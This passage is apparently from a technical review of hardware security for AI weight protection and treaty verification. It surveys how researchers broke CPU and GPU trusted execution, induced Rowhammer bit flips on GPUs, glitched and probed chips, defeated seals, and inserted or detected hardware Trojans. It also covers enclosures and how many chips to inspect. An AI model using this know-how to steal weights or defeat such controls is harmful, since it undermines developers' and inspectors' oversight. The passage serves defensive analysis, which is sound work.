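Battering RAM, by De Meulemeester and colleagues at KU Leuven and in Britain, used a board that cost about $50. The board behaves normally while the machine starts, so it passes the processor's memory checks. It then redirects some memory addresses, which lets the attacker capture encrypted data and put it back at a different address or at a later time. This gave the team access to unencrypted enclave data on Intel's server SGX and defeated attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP. The board works with DDR4 memory, which is older than the DDR5 in current AI servers.

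WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, describes a passive attack. With second-hand equipment that cost less than $1,000, the team recorded traffic on a DDR4 bus and used repeated ciphertexts to work out a server's SGX attestation key. An attacker with that key can sign a report for a program that is not running in an enclave.

TEE.fail, from largely the same researchers, extended the method to DDR5, again for under $1,000. The attack affected Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The researchers extracted keys that let them forge TDX reports that passed Intel's verification. They also showed that the attack undermines NVIDIA's confidential computing.

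Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks fall outside their threat models, and they announced no patches when the results came out. But vendors partly choose which attacks to address. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns a physical attack on its security processor, which AMD also classes as outside its threat model but decided to mitigate in December 2025. Firmware updates can fix some physical attacks. Repairing the memory encryption would probably require new processors, and checking that data is current would take up memory and reduce speed. Operators can instead use enclosures that keep attackers away from the bus.

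### Fabricked and untrusted boot firmware

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) broke AMD's SEV-SNP without physical access to the hardware. Modern AMD server processors consist of several dies joined by a network called Infinity Fabric, which routes memory requests. The motherboard's boot firmware sets up part of this routing, and AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted because the cloud company controls it.

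AMD's security processor locks the boot firmware out of the routing settings only when that firmware requests the lock, even though AMD had declared the firmware untrusted. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains that malicious firmware can leave out the request.

A second flaw let an attacker exploit the open settings. Schlüter and colleagues found that the fabric applied its rules for peripheral devices before its rules for main memory. They used this to divert the security processor's writes while it set up the table that protects each page of a virtual machine's memory. The writes were lost, but the processor still reported that SEV-SNP had started correctly.

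The host could then read and change protected memory. The researchers forged attestation reports, which would let a malicious virtual machine pass as an approved one. They also switched a virtual machine into debug mode after it passed attestation, which let the host decrypt its memory. According to Tom's Hardware, the attack worked every time.

The ETH Zurich team reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025 and published it in April 2026. The team confirmed it on Zen 5 processors, and AMD released updates for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives it a severity of 5.9 out of 10. The score reflects harm to the virtual machine's integrity but none to its confidentiality, which seems inconsistent with a demonstration in which the host decrypted memory.

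A patch does not protect a customer whose cloud provider chooses not to install it. Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), a server maker's list of fixes, gives the minimum security version that an updated processor should report. The customer has to configure the verifier to reject any lower version.

| Attack | Assumption that failed | Equipment | Platforms | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
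| Battering RAM | Memory passes start-up checks and then stays honest | About $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP (DDR4) | Out of scope; no patch announced |
| WireTap | Nobody watches the memory bus | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX (DDR4) | Out of scope; no patch announced |
| TEE.fail | Nobody watches the memory bus | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP (DDR5) | Out of scope; no patch announced |
| Fabricked | Untrusted firmware locks the routing settings | None; control of the host's software | AMD SEV-SNP | Patched |

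Schlüter and colleagues chose AMD partly because they could study it. Intel's equivalent check is proprietary and undocumented, and they found it infeasible to analyse. The lack of a known Fabricked attack on Intel processors is therefore weak evidence that they are safe.

Besides Fabricked, researchers published at least two other flaws in SEV-SNP in 2026. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) changed the addresses of devices inside the chip to make the security processor write values of the attacker's choice. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found that SEV-SNP cannot guarantee integrity while simultaneous multithreading, which runs two programs on one core, is enabled. Gu and colleagues cite eight earlier security studies of AMD's technology and four of Intel's.

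### How a broken CPU exposes the GPU

None of these attacks requires defeating the GPU's own hardware. GPU memory sits inside the chip's package, out of reach of a device on the memory bus. But on an H100 system, the confidential virtual machine holds the weights before sending them to the GPU. It also holds the session keys and has full authority to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of this virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

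An attacker who uses Fabricked to read the virtual machine's memory can copy the weights from the CPU's side, or take the session keys and decrypt the traffic to the GPU. This works even though the GPU's fused key is still secret, its firmware is genuine and its report is accurate.

TEE.fail demonstrated another attack, which uses forged CPU reports. The attacker runs the customer's software in an unprotected virtual machine and signs a false report with the stolen CPU key. A genuine GPU elsewhere supplies its own signed report. Both signatures are valid, but they do not prove that the GPU is attached to a protected CPU.

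Thiergart and colleagues want a design in which only the accelerator can decrypt the data. That would close much of this gap, but the accelerator would then need its own way to check who is allowed to use the weights.

### How much to rely on a TEE

Anthropic calls confidential inference one component of a broader effort to protect weights, and there is a strong case for using it that way. Many of the attack routes RAND collected need no physical access to the server. If an intruder uses one of them to take over the hypervisor, a working TEE ensures that they find only encrypted memory. If the operator also controls access to the building, a thief must get inside to carry out a memory-bus attack. This protection is worth the few per cent of throughput lost when serving a model.

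The argument against relying on TEEs is strongest when the attacker owns the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote an industry body, the Confidential Computing Consortium, whose goal is to make access by a platform's owner "not an economically or logically viable attack". Using equipment that costs less than $1,000 to copy the weights of a model that cost $100 million to train is plainly viable. The owner also has unlimited time with the server and no guards to get past. Under a treaty, the monitored party may own the machines, in which case their TEEs would be poor evidence that it was complying.

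An attacker who steals keys can also do damage beyond the server they opened, because they can sign reports for machines that do not exist. Manufacturers can revoke a stolen key only if they learn of the theft, and an attacker who only listens to the bus leaves no trace in any report.

Model owners can limit this danger by releasing the keys that decrypt the weights only to listed machines. CPU and GPU certificates identify individual chips, so a key stolen from an unlisted server could not be used to obtain the weights, and the attacker would have to open a listed machine. The owner then depends on an accurate inventory and on guards and enclosures for every machine on it.

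## Induced faults, physical tampering and protective enclosures

A proof about a chip's design assumes that on every clock cycle the chip moves from its current state to the next state the design specifies. The chip does this reliably only within certain limits of voltage, temperature and light. Outside those limits, a register can take a value the design would never give it, and the proof no longer applies. The constant-time password check provably accepts only the right password, but if a disturbance changes its *match* wire from 0 to 1, the device accepts any guess. Causing such a disturbance deliberately is called fault injection. An attacker with enough access can also open the chip and read its signals directly, which is called probing.

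### Rowhammer on GPUs

Software alone can cause some physical faults. Computer memory (DRAM) stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program activates one row many thousands of times in quick succession, and charge leaks from the neighbouring rows until a bit there flips. Memory protection does not stop this because the program never accesses the row it changes. Manufacturers added circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours, but these circuits can track only a few rows at a time, and attackers overwhelm them by activating decoy rows.

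Researchers had attacked CPU memory this way for a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, did it on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. Only eight bits would flip in the four memory banks they tested, but flipping one was enough to ruin a model. The weights were 16-bit numbers, each with an exponent that sets its scale. Changing the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 65,536, so a weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277. One such flip in each of five image-recognition models reduced their average accuracy from 71 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. The attack took about eight attempts, each hitting a different weight. Flips in a number's less significant bits did almost no harm.

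A later attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), could steal data as well as damage it. It flipped bits in the tables that record which parts of GPU memory a program may use, which let an ordinary program read and write all of that memory. The researchers copied secret keys from NVIDIA's cryptographic library and weights from a language model. They also took over the host computer, although it had an IOMMU, a unit that limits which host memory a device can reach. They did this by corrupting some data structures that NVIDIA's driver trusted and the GPU could still write to.

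Both attacks required error-correcting code (ECC) to be off. With ECC on, these cards store about one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets them correct one flipped bit and detect two. On the A6000, ECC takes up about 6 per cent of the memory, and it slowed machine-learning tests by 3 to 10 per cent. GPUBreach found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default on cards of this type. NVIDIA recommended turning it on.

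That advice held for about a year. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found how to activate the rows next to the target more often than the decoys, and how to time these activations to evade the memory's own defence. This caused so many more bit flips that several sometimes fell within the same 16 bytes.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte, A6000 with ECC off | Result | Works with ECC on? |
|---|---|---|---|
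| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy | No |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Control of GPU and host | No |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Control of GPU and host | Yes |

With ECC on, GPUThor caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000, each of which forced a GPU reset. It also produced one triple flip that ECC "corrected" to the wrong value without reporting an error, and used that flip to take over the host even with the IOMMU on. Double flips also allowed a takeover, because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting the error, but only with the IOMMU off. Preparation took four days and the final step took less than two minutes.

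NVIDIA now recommends combining ECC with an IOMMU and monitoring error counts, according to OSG (2026), a security notice for research computing centres. A driver update does not remove the Rowhammer flaw, and The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the researchers think a complete fix needs new hardware. Error counts can reveal an attack, but the GPUThor team found that the counter for corrected errors mostly stops increasing after a few thousand errors.

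Frontier data centres mostly use accelerators with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the accelerator's package. GPUHammer produced no bit flips on an A100 and GPUThor none on an A30, which both use HBM, but this is weak evidence that HBM is safe. The GPUHammer paper cites laboratory tests in which bits in one generation, HBM2, flipped after about 20,000 activations of a row, compared with 12,300 on the A6000. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) found a related effect in all four HBM2 chips it tested, although it left the cells without a refresh for at least a second, far longer than a working GPU would. Error correction inside newer memory chips may also hide single flips from researchers.

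In all three papers, the attacker has to run code on the target GPU. A developer is protected from such attacks by other customers if it either never shares its GPUs with outsiders or uses NVIDIA's confidential mode, which gives a whole GPU to one customer. Untrusted code in the developer's own cluster is still a danger.

### Glitching and probing

Other faults require control of the chip's power supply. In voltage glitching, an attacker briefly changes the voltage so that the chip makes a mistake at a chosen moment. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a study of hardware-enforced guarantees for AI, say the usual target is the signature check at start-up. If the check wrongly passes, the chip runs the attacker's firmware.

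In 2021 Buhren and colleagues used voltage glitching to take control of the firmware on the security processor in three generations of AMD chips. They extracted keys that let them forge attestation reports, as some of the memory-bus attacks on TEEs also did. In the same year Bittner and colleagues glitched NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a chip used in cars, and bypassed all of its start-up security. Plundervolt, published in 2019, required no physical access to the board. It used Intel's own software controls to lower the voltage and recovered keys from SGX enclaves. Intel responded by letting owners disable those controls.

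Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed in 1997 that a single faulty signature can also reveal a key. To save time, many devices calculate an RSA signature in two halves, one for each of the key's two secret prime numbers. If a fault spoils one half, the signature is still correct with respect to the other prime, and anyone who sees it can calculate that prime. A signing device with a complete proof of correctness and noninterference could lose its key this way, because the proof holds only if the device computes correctly.

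Probing usually requires more skill. In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky extracted secrets from an Infineon security chip by removing its protective wiring and touching its internal connections with a fine needle. The attack took him about six months to develop. Probing does not always require a needle, because silicon is partly transparent to infrared light. Laboratories that diagnose faulty chips use laser microscopes to watch transistors switch through the back of the chip. In 2017 Tajik and colleagues used one to read decrypted design data from a programmable chip without thinning or polishing the silicon. They estimated that an attacker would need fewer than 10 working days.

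| Attack | Access | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plundervolt (2019) | Administrator's software | None | Keys from Intel SGX |
| Skorobogatov and Anderson (2002) | Opened chip | Microscope and $30 camera flash | Changed bits in a microcontroller |
| Buhren and colleagues (2021) | Motherboard | Inexpensive electronics | AMD firmware control and attestation keys |
| Tajik and colleagues (2017) | Back of the chip | Laser microscope | Decrypted design data |
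| Tarnovsky (2010) | Opened chip | Chip laboratory | Secrets from a security chip |

Evaluators score such attacks by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment they require. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, adapts this scoring to devices with protective enclosures. Developing the attack is often the hardest part, and the attacker can do it on chips bought for practice. Glitching the next motherboard of the same type then takes much less effort. Probing remains slow for every chip, so it is better suited to extracting one valuable key than to altering 10,000 accelerators.

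### Redundancy and sensors

Designers can build a circuit to detect its own faults. The password check could represent "accept" as 10010110 and "reject" as 01101001 and treat any other pattern as an attack. An attacker would then have to flip all eight bits instead of one. A signing device can verify each signature before releasing it, which stops the RSA attack. More generally, a chip can do a calculation twice and compare the results. An attacker can still succeed by disturbing both runs in the same way or by disturbing the comparison.

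Running every computation twice would halve an accelerator's output. Most of its work is matrix multiplication, for which Freivalds published a faster check in 1977. To test whether C = A × B, the checker picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. For matrices with n rows and columns, the multiplication takes about 2n³ operations and the check about 6n². At n = 4,096 the check adds less than 0.1 per cent to the arithmetic. Accelerators round their results, so the checker has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker might hide small changes among them. The check would also pass if Rowhammer had changed a weight before the multiplication began, because the chip would still multiply the altered matrix correctly. Detecting that change requires comparing a hash of the stored weights with a known correct hash.

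Sensors detect the cause of a fault rather than its effect. A chip can monitor its voltage, clock, temperature and exposure to light, and stop running or erase its keys when a reading leaves the normal range. That range is hard to set on an accelerator because its voltage changes as workloads start and stop. A narrow range causes false alarms, while a wide one can let an attacker's brief glitch go undetected.

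### Meshes and physically unclonable functions

Designers cover a chip or a whole circuit board with a mesh of fine wires to keep probes out. A monitoring circuit measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance and raises an alarm if a wire breaks or touches another. A mesh on the front of a chip does not protect against a microscope at the back. Meshes also leave gaps. In 2008 Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson studied two card payment terminals with tamper sensors, and on one they could reach an unprotected data line with a bent paperclip.

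An ordinary mesh needs a battery, because an attacker could otherwise unplug the device before cutting the mesh. A physically unclonable function (PUF) can remove the need for a battery. It derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences that are stable in one device but vary between devices. If the PUF measures the mesh itself, cutting the mesh changes the measurements, so the key can no longer be derived, even if the power was off during the attack.

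Immler and colleagues built such covers in 2019 from standard flexible circuit board and tested 115 of them, including with physical attacks and under changing environmental conditions. They aimed for roughly the second-highest level of FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic devices, which suggests that removing the battery reduces protection somewhat.

Petrie and Aarne note that deriving a key from a PUF can take seconds, while a device must respond to some attacks within milliseconds. The key also has to sit in ordinary registers while the device uses it, and a probe could read it there. Some PUFs can be cloned, despite the name. In 2013 Helfmeier and colleagues copied one chip's memory-based PUF by physically altering a second chip until it gave the same response.

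### IBM's coprocessors

The established example of a tamper-responding enclosure is the one around IBM's series of cryptographic coprocessors, which banks use to protect keys. IBM wrapped the electronics of the 4758, introduced in the 1990s, in a conductive mesh set in resin. Batteries keep the sensors running when the machine is off. If the mesh breaks, or the voltage, temperature or radiation leaves its permitted range, the device erases its keys. The device treats low temperatures as an attack because chilled memory can keep its contents for a while after losing power.

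Petrie and Aarne count four devices with the highest FIPS 140 rating, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines, and know of no public break of any of them. They mention that an older IBM coprocessor was broken. In 2001 Bond and Clayton extracted keys from an IBM 4758, but they used a flaw in the commands its banking software accepted and left the enclosure intact. The lack of a public break is weaker evidence of what states can do. Petrie and Aarne think that national attackers could probably defeat the best enclosures available, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

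An accelerator is much harder to enclose than a coprocessor.

| | IBM coprocessor | One accelerator | Rack of 72 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | At most 75 W, the limit of its slot | Up to 1,200 W | About 120,000 W |
| What crosses the enclosure | Power and data | Power, fast data links, cooling | Power, network cables, coolant pipes |
| Repair | Replace the card | Replace the board | Open the enclosure or leave faulty parts inside |

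Resin would trap the chip's heat. An enclosure that fits between the chip and its cooler must be very thin and conduct heat well. An enclosure that surrounds both must let air or liquid through. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal foam, which blocks a straight path for a probe. A sealed loop of coolant could instead pass its heat to a second loop at the enclosure wall.

A rack-sized enclosure would be easier to add to existing hardware, but accelerators break often. Meta reported around 200 failures of GPUs or their memory in 54 days while it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. At that rate, a rack of 72 GPUs would have about six failures a year. Not every failure requires a replacement, but an operator who could never open the enclosure would need spare accelerators inside it.

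The most relevant published test used ordinary servers. In 2022, Staat and colleagues sent radio waves through a closed metal case and monitored their reflections for changes. Under ideal conditions, the system detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick inserted 16 millimetres into the case. In a running server, the needle had to be 1 millimetre thick and inserted 40 millimetres to be detected reliably. Petrie and Aarne note that the tests used only metal probes. No published attack test appears to cover an enclosure around a liquid-cooled accelerator or rack.

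### Seals, and what tamper evidence can support

A cheaper option is to make tampering visible afterwards, as nuclear inspectors have long done by putting seals on containers and cameras. Seals have a poor record against experts. In 1997 Johnston and Garcia of Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that they had learned quick, cheap, low-tech ways to defeat all 94 seal designs they examined. The designs came from companies and the US government, and many were in use for important purposes.

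Defeating one seal in a laboratory is still easier than defeating thousands in a working data centre without leaving a mark. Suppose a country has promised not to tamper with its 100,000 accelerators but secretly opens 1,000. If inspectors examine 300 at random and recognise every opened one, the chance that they miss the violation is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. If they recognise only half of the opened ones, that chance rises to 22 per cent. Cameras and a second, different seal would make detection more likely.

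Tamper evidence therefore suits claims about past conduct. An inspector who finds an opened enclosure learns that its records are unreliable, and the owner faces the consequences. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that tamper evidence, rather than absolute tamper-proofing, is the right standard for governing AI hardware in general, as it is for the International Atomic Energy Agency.

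The argument fails for promises about the future. A government that has decided to leave a treaty does not mind if inspectors see broken seals, so it can cut out the guarantee processor that enforces the limits and keep using the accelerators. To make the promise binding, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before anyone can remove the limits. It also has to respond before anyone can extract secret keys, because detecting the theft afterwards does not make the keys secret again.

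Erasing a key is enough to protect data, but someone could load a new key and reuse the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe ways to disable the chip, such as a voltage surge from stored charge, or one-time switches built into the chip that permanently change its circuits. Only the voltage surge could be added to existing accelerators. A less destructive design would encrypt firmware that the accelerator needs and tie the key to a physical unclonable function (PUF) in the enclosure. However, one employee who leaked the firmware could unlock every opened device.

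### The cost of false alarms

Permanent disablement makes false alarms expensive. No measured rate for accelerator enclosures has been published, so assume that each gives one false alarm in 1,000 years on average and that an accelerator costs $40,000. A cluster of 100,000 would then have:

100,000 × 1/1,000 = 100 false alarms a year

They would destroy $4 million of hardware a year, or 0.1 per cent of the cluster's $4 billion value. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would typically accept an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent, so this is affordable. About two interruptions a week would also matter little, since Meta's much smaller cluster had nearly eight unexpected ones a day.

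The calculation assumes that alarms are independent, but a cooling failure or a faulty firmware update could set off thousands at once. If the chance of losing the whole cluster this way were 1 per cent a year, the expected loss would be $40 million a year, ten times the cost of the independent alarms. A saboteur could also trigger the alarms on purpose. Inspectors would have to investigate every alarm, because a cheater could pass off a real break-in as a false alarm.

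### What can be proved

The digital part of an enclosure's defences is small enough for formal verification. Engineers could prove that an alarm signal always leads to the erasure of every key register within a fixed number of cycles, and that no command can cancel it. They can also prove that a redundant circuit detects any fault that flips up to a stated number of bits. In 2022 Nasahl and colleagues published SYNFI, a tool for this kind of analysis, and used it to find weaknesses in the encryption block of the OpenTitan root of trust, which they then helped to repair. SYNFI examines the circuit after design software has generated it from the RTL, because that software tends to remove duplicate logic as unnecessary. It does not detect chips altered during manufacture.

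Only physical tests can show whether a drill breaks the mesh, whether a sensor notices a short glitch, and whether a cold memory chip loses its key. The numbers used in the proofs also have to come from tests. For example, a memory controller could be proven to refresh a row's neighbours before anyone can activate the row 10,000 times. According to figures collected by Lin and colleagues, that would have protected DDR3 memory, whose bits flipped after 139,000 activations, but not the later LPDDR4 chips, whose bits flipped after 4,800.

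## Checking that the manufactured chip matches the verified design

A proof about a chip's RTL is of little use if the factory builds a different circuit. Several companies convert the design from one form to another before it becomes a working accelerator, and someone at each stage could change it. IHP's *Threat from Hardware Trojans* (2024), which summarises a study for Germany's federal cybersecurity office, reports that manipulation at any manufacturing step could impair a chip's security or function.

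### From RTL to a chip with keys

Synthesis software first turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The gates come from a library of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that the foundry, the company that manufactures the chip, usually supplies. Other software places the cells and routes the wires to produce a layout, a file that gives the shapes on every layer. A mask shop uses the layout to make masks, the stencils through which light prints the layers onto silicon. The foundry makes the chips, another company may package them, and someone loads the cryptographic keys.

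| Step | Usual check | Whom the check trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Software proves that the RTL and netlist compute the same function | The maker of the checking tool; the foundry's description of its cells |
| Layout | Software extracts a circuit from the layout and compares it with the netlist | The maker of the tool; the foundry's rules |
| Masks | Signature on the layout file; scan of the finished masks | The mask shop; everyone who handles the file after the signature check |
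| Fabrication | Electrical tests; microscope images of a few chips | The foundry; the laboratory |
| Packaging | Functional tests; X-rays | The packaging company; the test operator |
| Key provisioning | Certificate that links a key to a chip | Whoever generates, loads and certifies the keys |

The design-stage checks are the strongest. Tools that compare RTL with a netlist usually match the registers one by one, so a proof about what happens on each clock cycle still applies to the netlist. Synthesis can break defences against faults and against information leaking through power use, for example by reordering the steps of a masked calculation, so engineers have to check those defences again.

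From the masks onwards, the evidence comes from measurement instead of proof. Mask shops distort the design's shapes to compensate for the way light blurs them, so anyone comparing a scan with the design has to allow for these differences. Engineers derive factory tests from the intended netlist to find accidental defects, so the tests may never activate a circuit that someone added later.

An outsider who distrusts the designer has a harder task. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the problem of matching a scanned layout to a hardware description as an open research problem. The outsider could rerun the design software, but it may not produce the same layout twice, and running it on a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

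Keys and boot code need separate checks. Anyone who copies a key while loading it can later impersonate the chip, even if every transistor is correct. A chip can generate its own key, but the buyer then has to trust its random number generator. Manufacturers often build the first boot code permanently into the chip. This code helps compute its own hash, so a malicious version might report the hash of the approved one. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors may need to use a microscope to examine the memory that stores this code.

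### Dopant and analogue Trojans

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change made to a chip during its design or manufacture. Many Trojans stay inactive until a rare event triggers them, such as the arrival of one particular 64-bit value, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal them.

In 2013 Becker and colleagues described a Trojan that adds no parts to a chip. Foundries implant small amounts of impurities, called dopants, to determine how each region of a transistor conducts. The team changed the dopants in selected transistors so that some signals stayed constant, leaving the wires and the visible shapes of the transistors unchanged. They applied this to a design based on Intel's published description of its random number generator, not to a manufactured Intel chip. For someone who knew the constants, the change cut the number of possible outputs from 2^128 to 2^32 (about 4 billion), few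 enough to search quickly. The output still passed standard statistical tests and the generator's own self-test.

A chip can have the right shapes and still compute the wrong function if its dopants have been changed. Sugawara and colleagues showed in 2014 that an electron microscope can distinguish dopants under suitable conditions. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, is therefore too pessimistic in describing such changes as invisible to most forms of inspection, including electron microscopy. Distinguishing dopants uniformly across a whole chip would probably be expensive and difficult, according to Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*.

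In 2016, Yang and colleagues published A2, a hardware backdoor triggered by a build-up of electrical charge. They added a tiny analogue circuit to empty space in the finished layout of an open-source processor and had the chip manufactured. A capacitor in the circuit gains a little charge each time a nearby wire switches, and the charge slowly leaks away. If a program makes the wire switch often enough in a short time, the capacitor fills and the circuit changes the bit that records whether the program has operating-system privileges. None of the ordinary programs the team ran triggered it.

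A state-machine model of the chip does not contain this trigger, because the charge is not stored in a register. Unlike a dopant change, A2 adds parts that a microscope could find. Designers can also make A2 harder to insert. *T-TER* (2019) proposes surrounding critical wires with guard wires, so that an attacker cannot connect to one without disturbing a guard wire.

### The Bochum inspection study

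Puschner, Moos and colleagues ran the best public test of how well inspectors can find altered cells. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that Moos had earlier designed chips in four manufacturing processes, from 90 down to 28 nanometres. Nobody could insert Trojans into the finished chips, so he changed the design files instead. The analysts then looked for mismatches without knowing what had changed or where. They prepared the chips chemically and mechanically, took several thousand electron microscope images of the lowest layers, and used software to compare each standard cell with the layout.

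The software found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three, all on the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells.

In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images. Their method locates the vertical connections in each cell and checks whether another type of cell would match their pattern better. The table covers the 24 changes that replaced one standard cell with another.

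| Process | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The perfect score in 2026 is weaker evidence than the 2023 result because the test was not blind. The images and design data were already public, and several members of the new team had worked on the original study.

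The new team also found that a careful attacker could have done better, because every library contained pairs of cells that perform different functions but look almost or exactly alike in the images. Most pairs were opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on, and an inverter, which reverses it. The 28-nanometre library had five pairs whose cells the method could not tell apart. A sharper microscope would not help much if the cells really have the same visible pattern.

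To show the danger, Dorschel and colleagues altered a layout of Ibex, the processor family on which Athalye and colleagues verified their certificate signer. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. The team did not manufacture the altered chip. One person with access to the layout file could make such a change without help from anyone else at the foundry.

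Designers can defend against this substitution by avoiding the nine cell types involved. Doing so increased the chip's area by only 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Designers must make this change before manufacture, so it cannot protect existing accelerators.

### Cost and leading-edge chips

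Neither team reports what the imaging cost. For the 28-nanometre chip, Dorschel and colleagues estimate about a day of computing on a laptop and two to four hours of manual review, after someone else had prepared the chip and taken the images. The inspected area was about two square millimetres, according to innovations-report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. NVIDIA's H100 measures 814 square millimetres, roughly 400 times that area, and has far smaller features.

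False alarms would also multiply. At the 2023 rate of one per 3,000 cells, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need about three working years to check them all.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on a complete leading-edge chip. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as features shrink, but they studied only one library at each size. X-ray imaging has shown finer detail. In 2024 Aidukas and colleagues used it to image part of a commercial chip made with a 7-nanometre process at a resolution of about 4 nanometres, but they needed a particle accelerator and a tiny sample cut from the chip.

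Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to speed up destructive inspection. Laboratories could strip several copies of a chip to different layers and image them at the same time, or they could examine only a small part of the chip, such as the root of trust. The second approach would make inspection far more practical but would miss a Trojan elsewhere, for example in a circuit that handles decrypted weights.

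### Infrared inspection

Destructive inspection also makes the inspected chip unusable, but Huang's method works on chips already on a circuit board. Silicon is transparent to infrared light above about 1,100 nanometres, and ordinary camera sensors still respond faintly just below that. Huang removed the infrared filter from a digital camera, shone 1,070-nanometre light through the back of a chip, and photographed the reflection from its lowest metal layers.

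The smallest visible detail is about one micrometre across, slightly more than the height of a logic gate in a 28-nanometre process. An inspector can therefore count memory blocks and see whether someone has added a large circuit, but cannot identify individual gates.

Huang proposes to cover the small features with self-tests. A Trojan could defeat a simple self-test by supplying the right answer, so the test should combine data from the chip's normal operation, which would make the answer take extra circuitry to fake. He estimates that at 28 nanometres, including a few bits of this data would force the attacker to add enough circuitry to show up in infrared. His calculation is rough and untested against a real Trojan, and smaller processes would need more data. A dopant change or cell swap adds nothing visible in infrared, so the self-test would have to catch it alone.

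The inspector must also have access to the back of the silicon. Many data-centre accelerators are mounted with the back facing the cooler, so an inspector might be able to examine the main chip after removing the cooler. Some of the newest manufacturing processes, including Intel's 18A, put metal power lines on the back, which would block the view.

### What an open design can show

Huang notes that inspectors of a closed chip do not know what they should be looking for. Two open designs for roots of trust reduce this problem, because anyone can read their RTL, test it or try to prove properties of it. OpenTitan, which Google and its partners announced in 2019, is a design for a security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed, is a block that chipmakers can build into data-centre processors and accelerators.

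Open RTL does not give outsiders everything they need to inspect the silicon. Foundries usually keep their cell libraries confidential, so the final layout may be secret even when the RTL is public. The open design also leaves out some circuits. OpenTitan needs foundry-specific analogue parts, and a company that uses Caliptra supplies the memories and fuses around it.

The published files also cannot show what is in a particular chip. The manufacturer may have used an older version, left a debugging mode enabled or inserted a Trojan. The chip might even contain a perfect copy of the open root of trust, but one that controls nothing. Baker and colleagues warn about such decoys. To rule one out, an inspector would have to trace the connections between the root of trust and the rest of the chip.

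Caliptra, an open design, can reduce the danger from copied factory keys. It lets an owner add random data after delivery and derives a second identity partly from that data. Someone who copied only the factory secret could not imitate that identity.

### How many chips to inspect

Because detailed inspection destroys the chip, buyers can apply it only to a sample. The arithmetic is the same as for finding opened enclosures. If an attacker has altered a fraction p of a very large batch, and an inspection recognises an altered chip with probability d, the chance of finding at least one among n chips picked at random is:

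1 − (1 − pd)^n

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip, the inspector must check at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − pd) chips, where p is the fraction of chips altered and d is the probability that inspection detects an altered chip. If 1 per cent are altered and inspection is perfect, this gives 298.1, so the inspector needs 299 chips.

| Share of chips altered | Perfect inspection | Inspection that catches half |
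|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 |

Destroying 299 accelerators at $40,000 each would cost about $12 million before laboratory fees, or 0.3 per cent of the value of a 100,000-chip cluster. A frontier developer or a government may be able to afford that, but laboratory capacity could be a tighter limit.

The numbers in the right-hand column also assume that the inspection has an independent 50 per cent chance of catching each altered chip. The chances may not be independent in practice. If an attacker changes the masks, every chip made with them has the same Trojan, and one good inspection is enough to find it. But if the Trojan uses a cell that looks identical to the correct one, the inspection will miss it in every chip, and inspecting more chips will not help.

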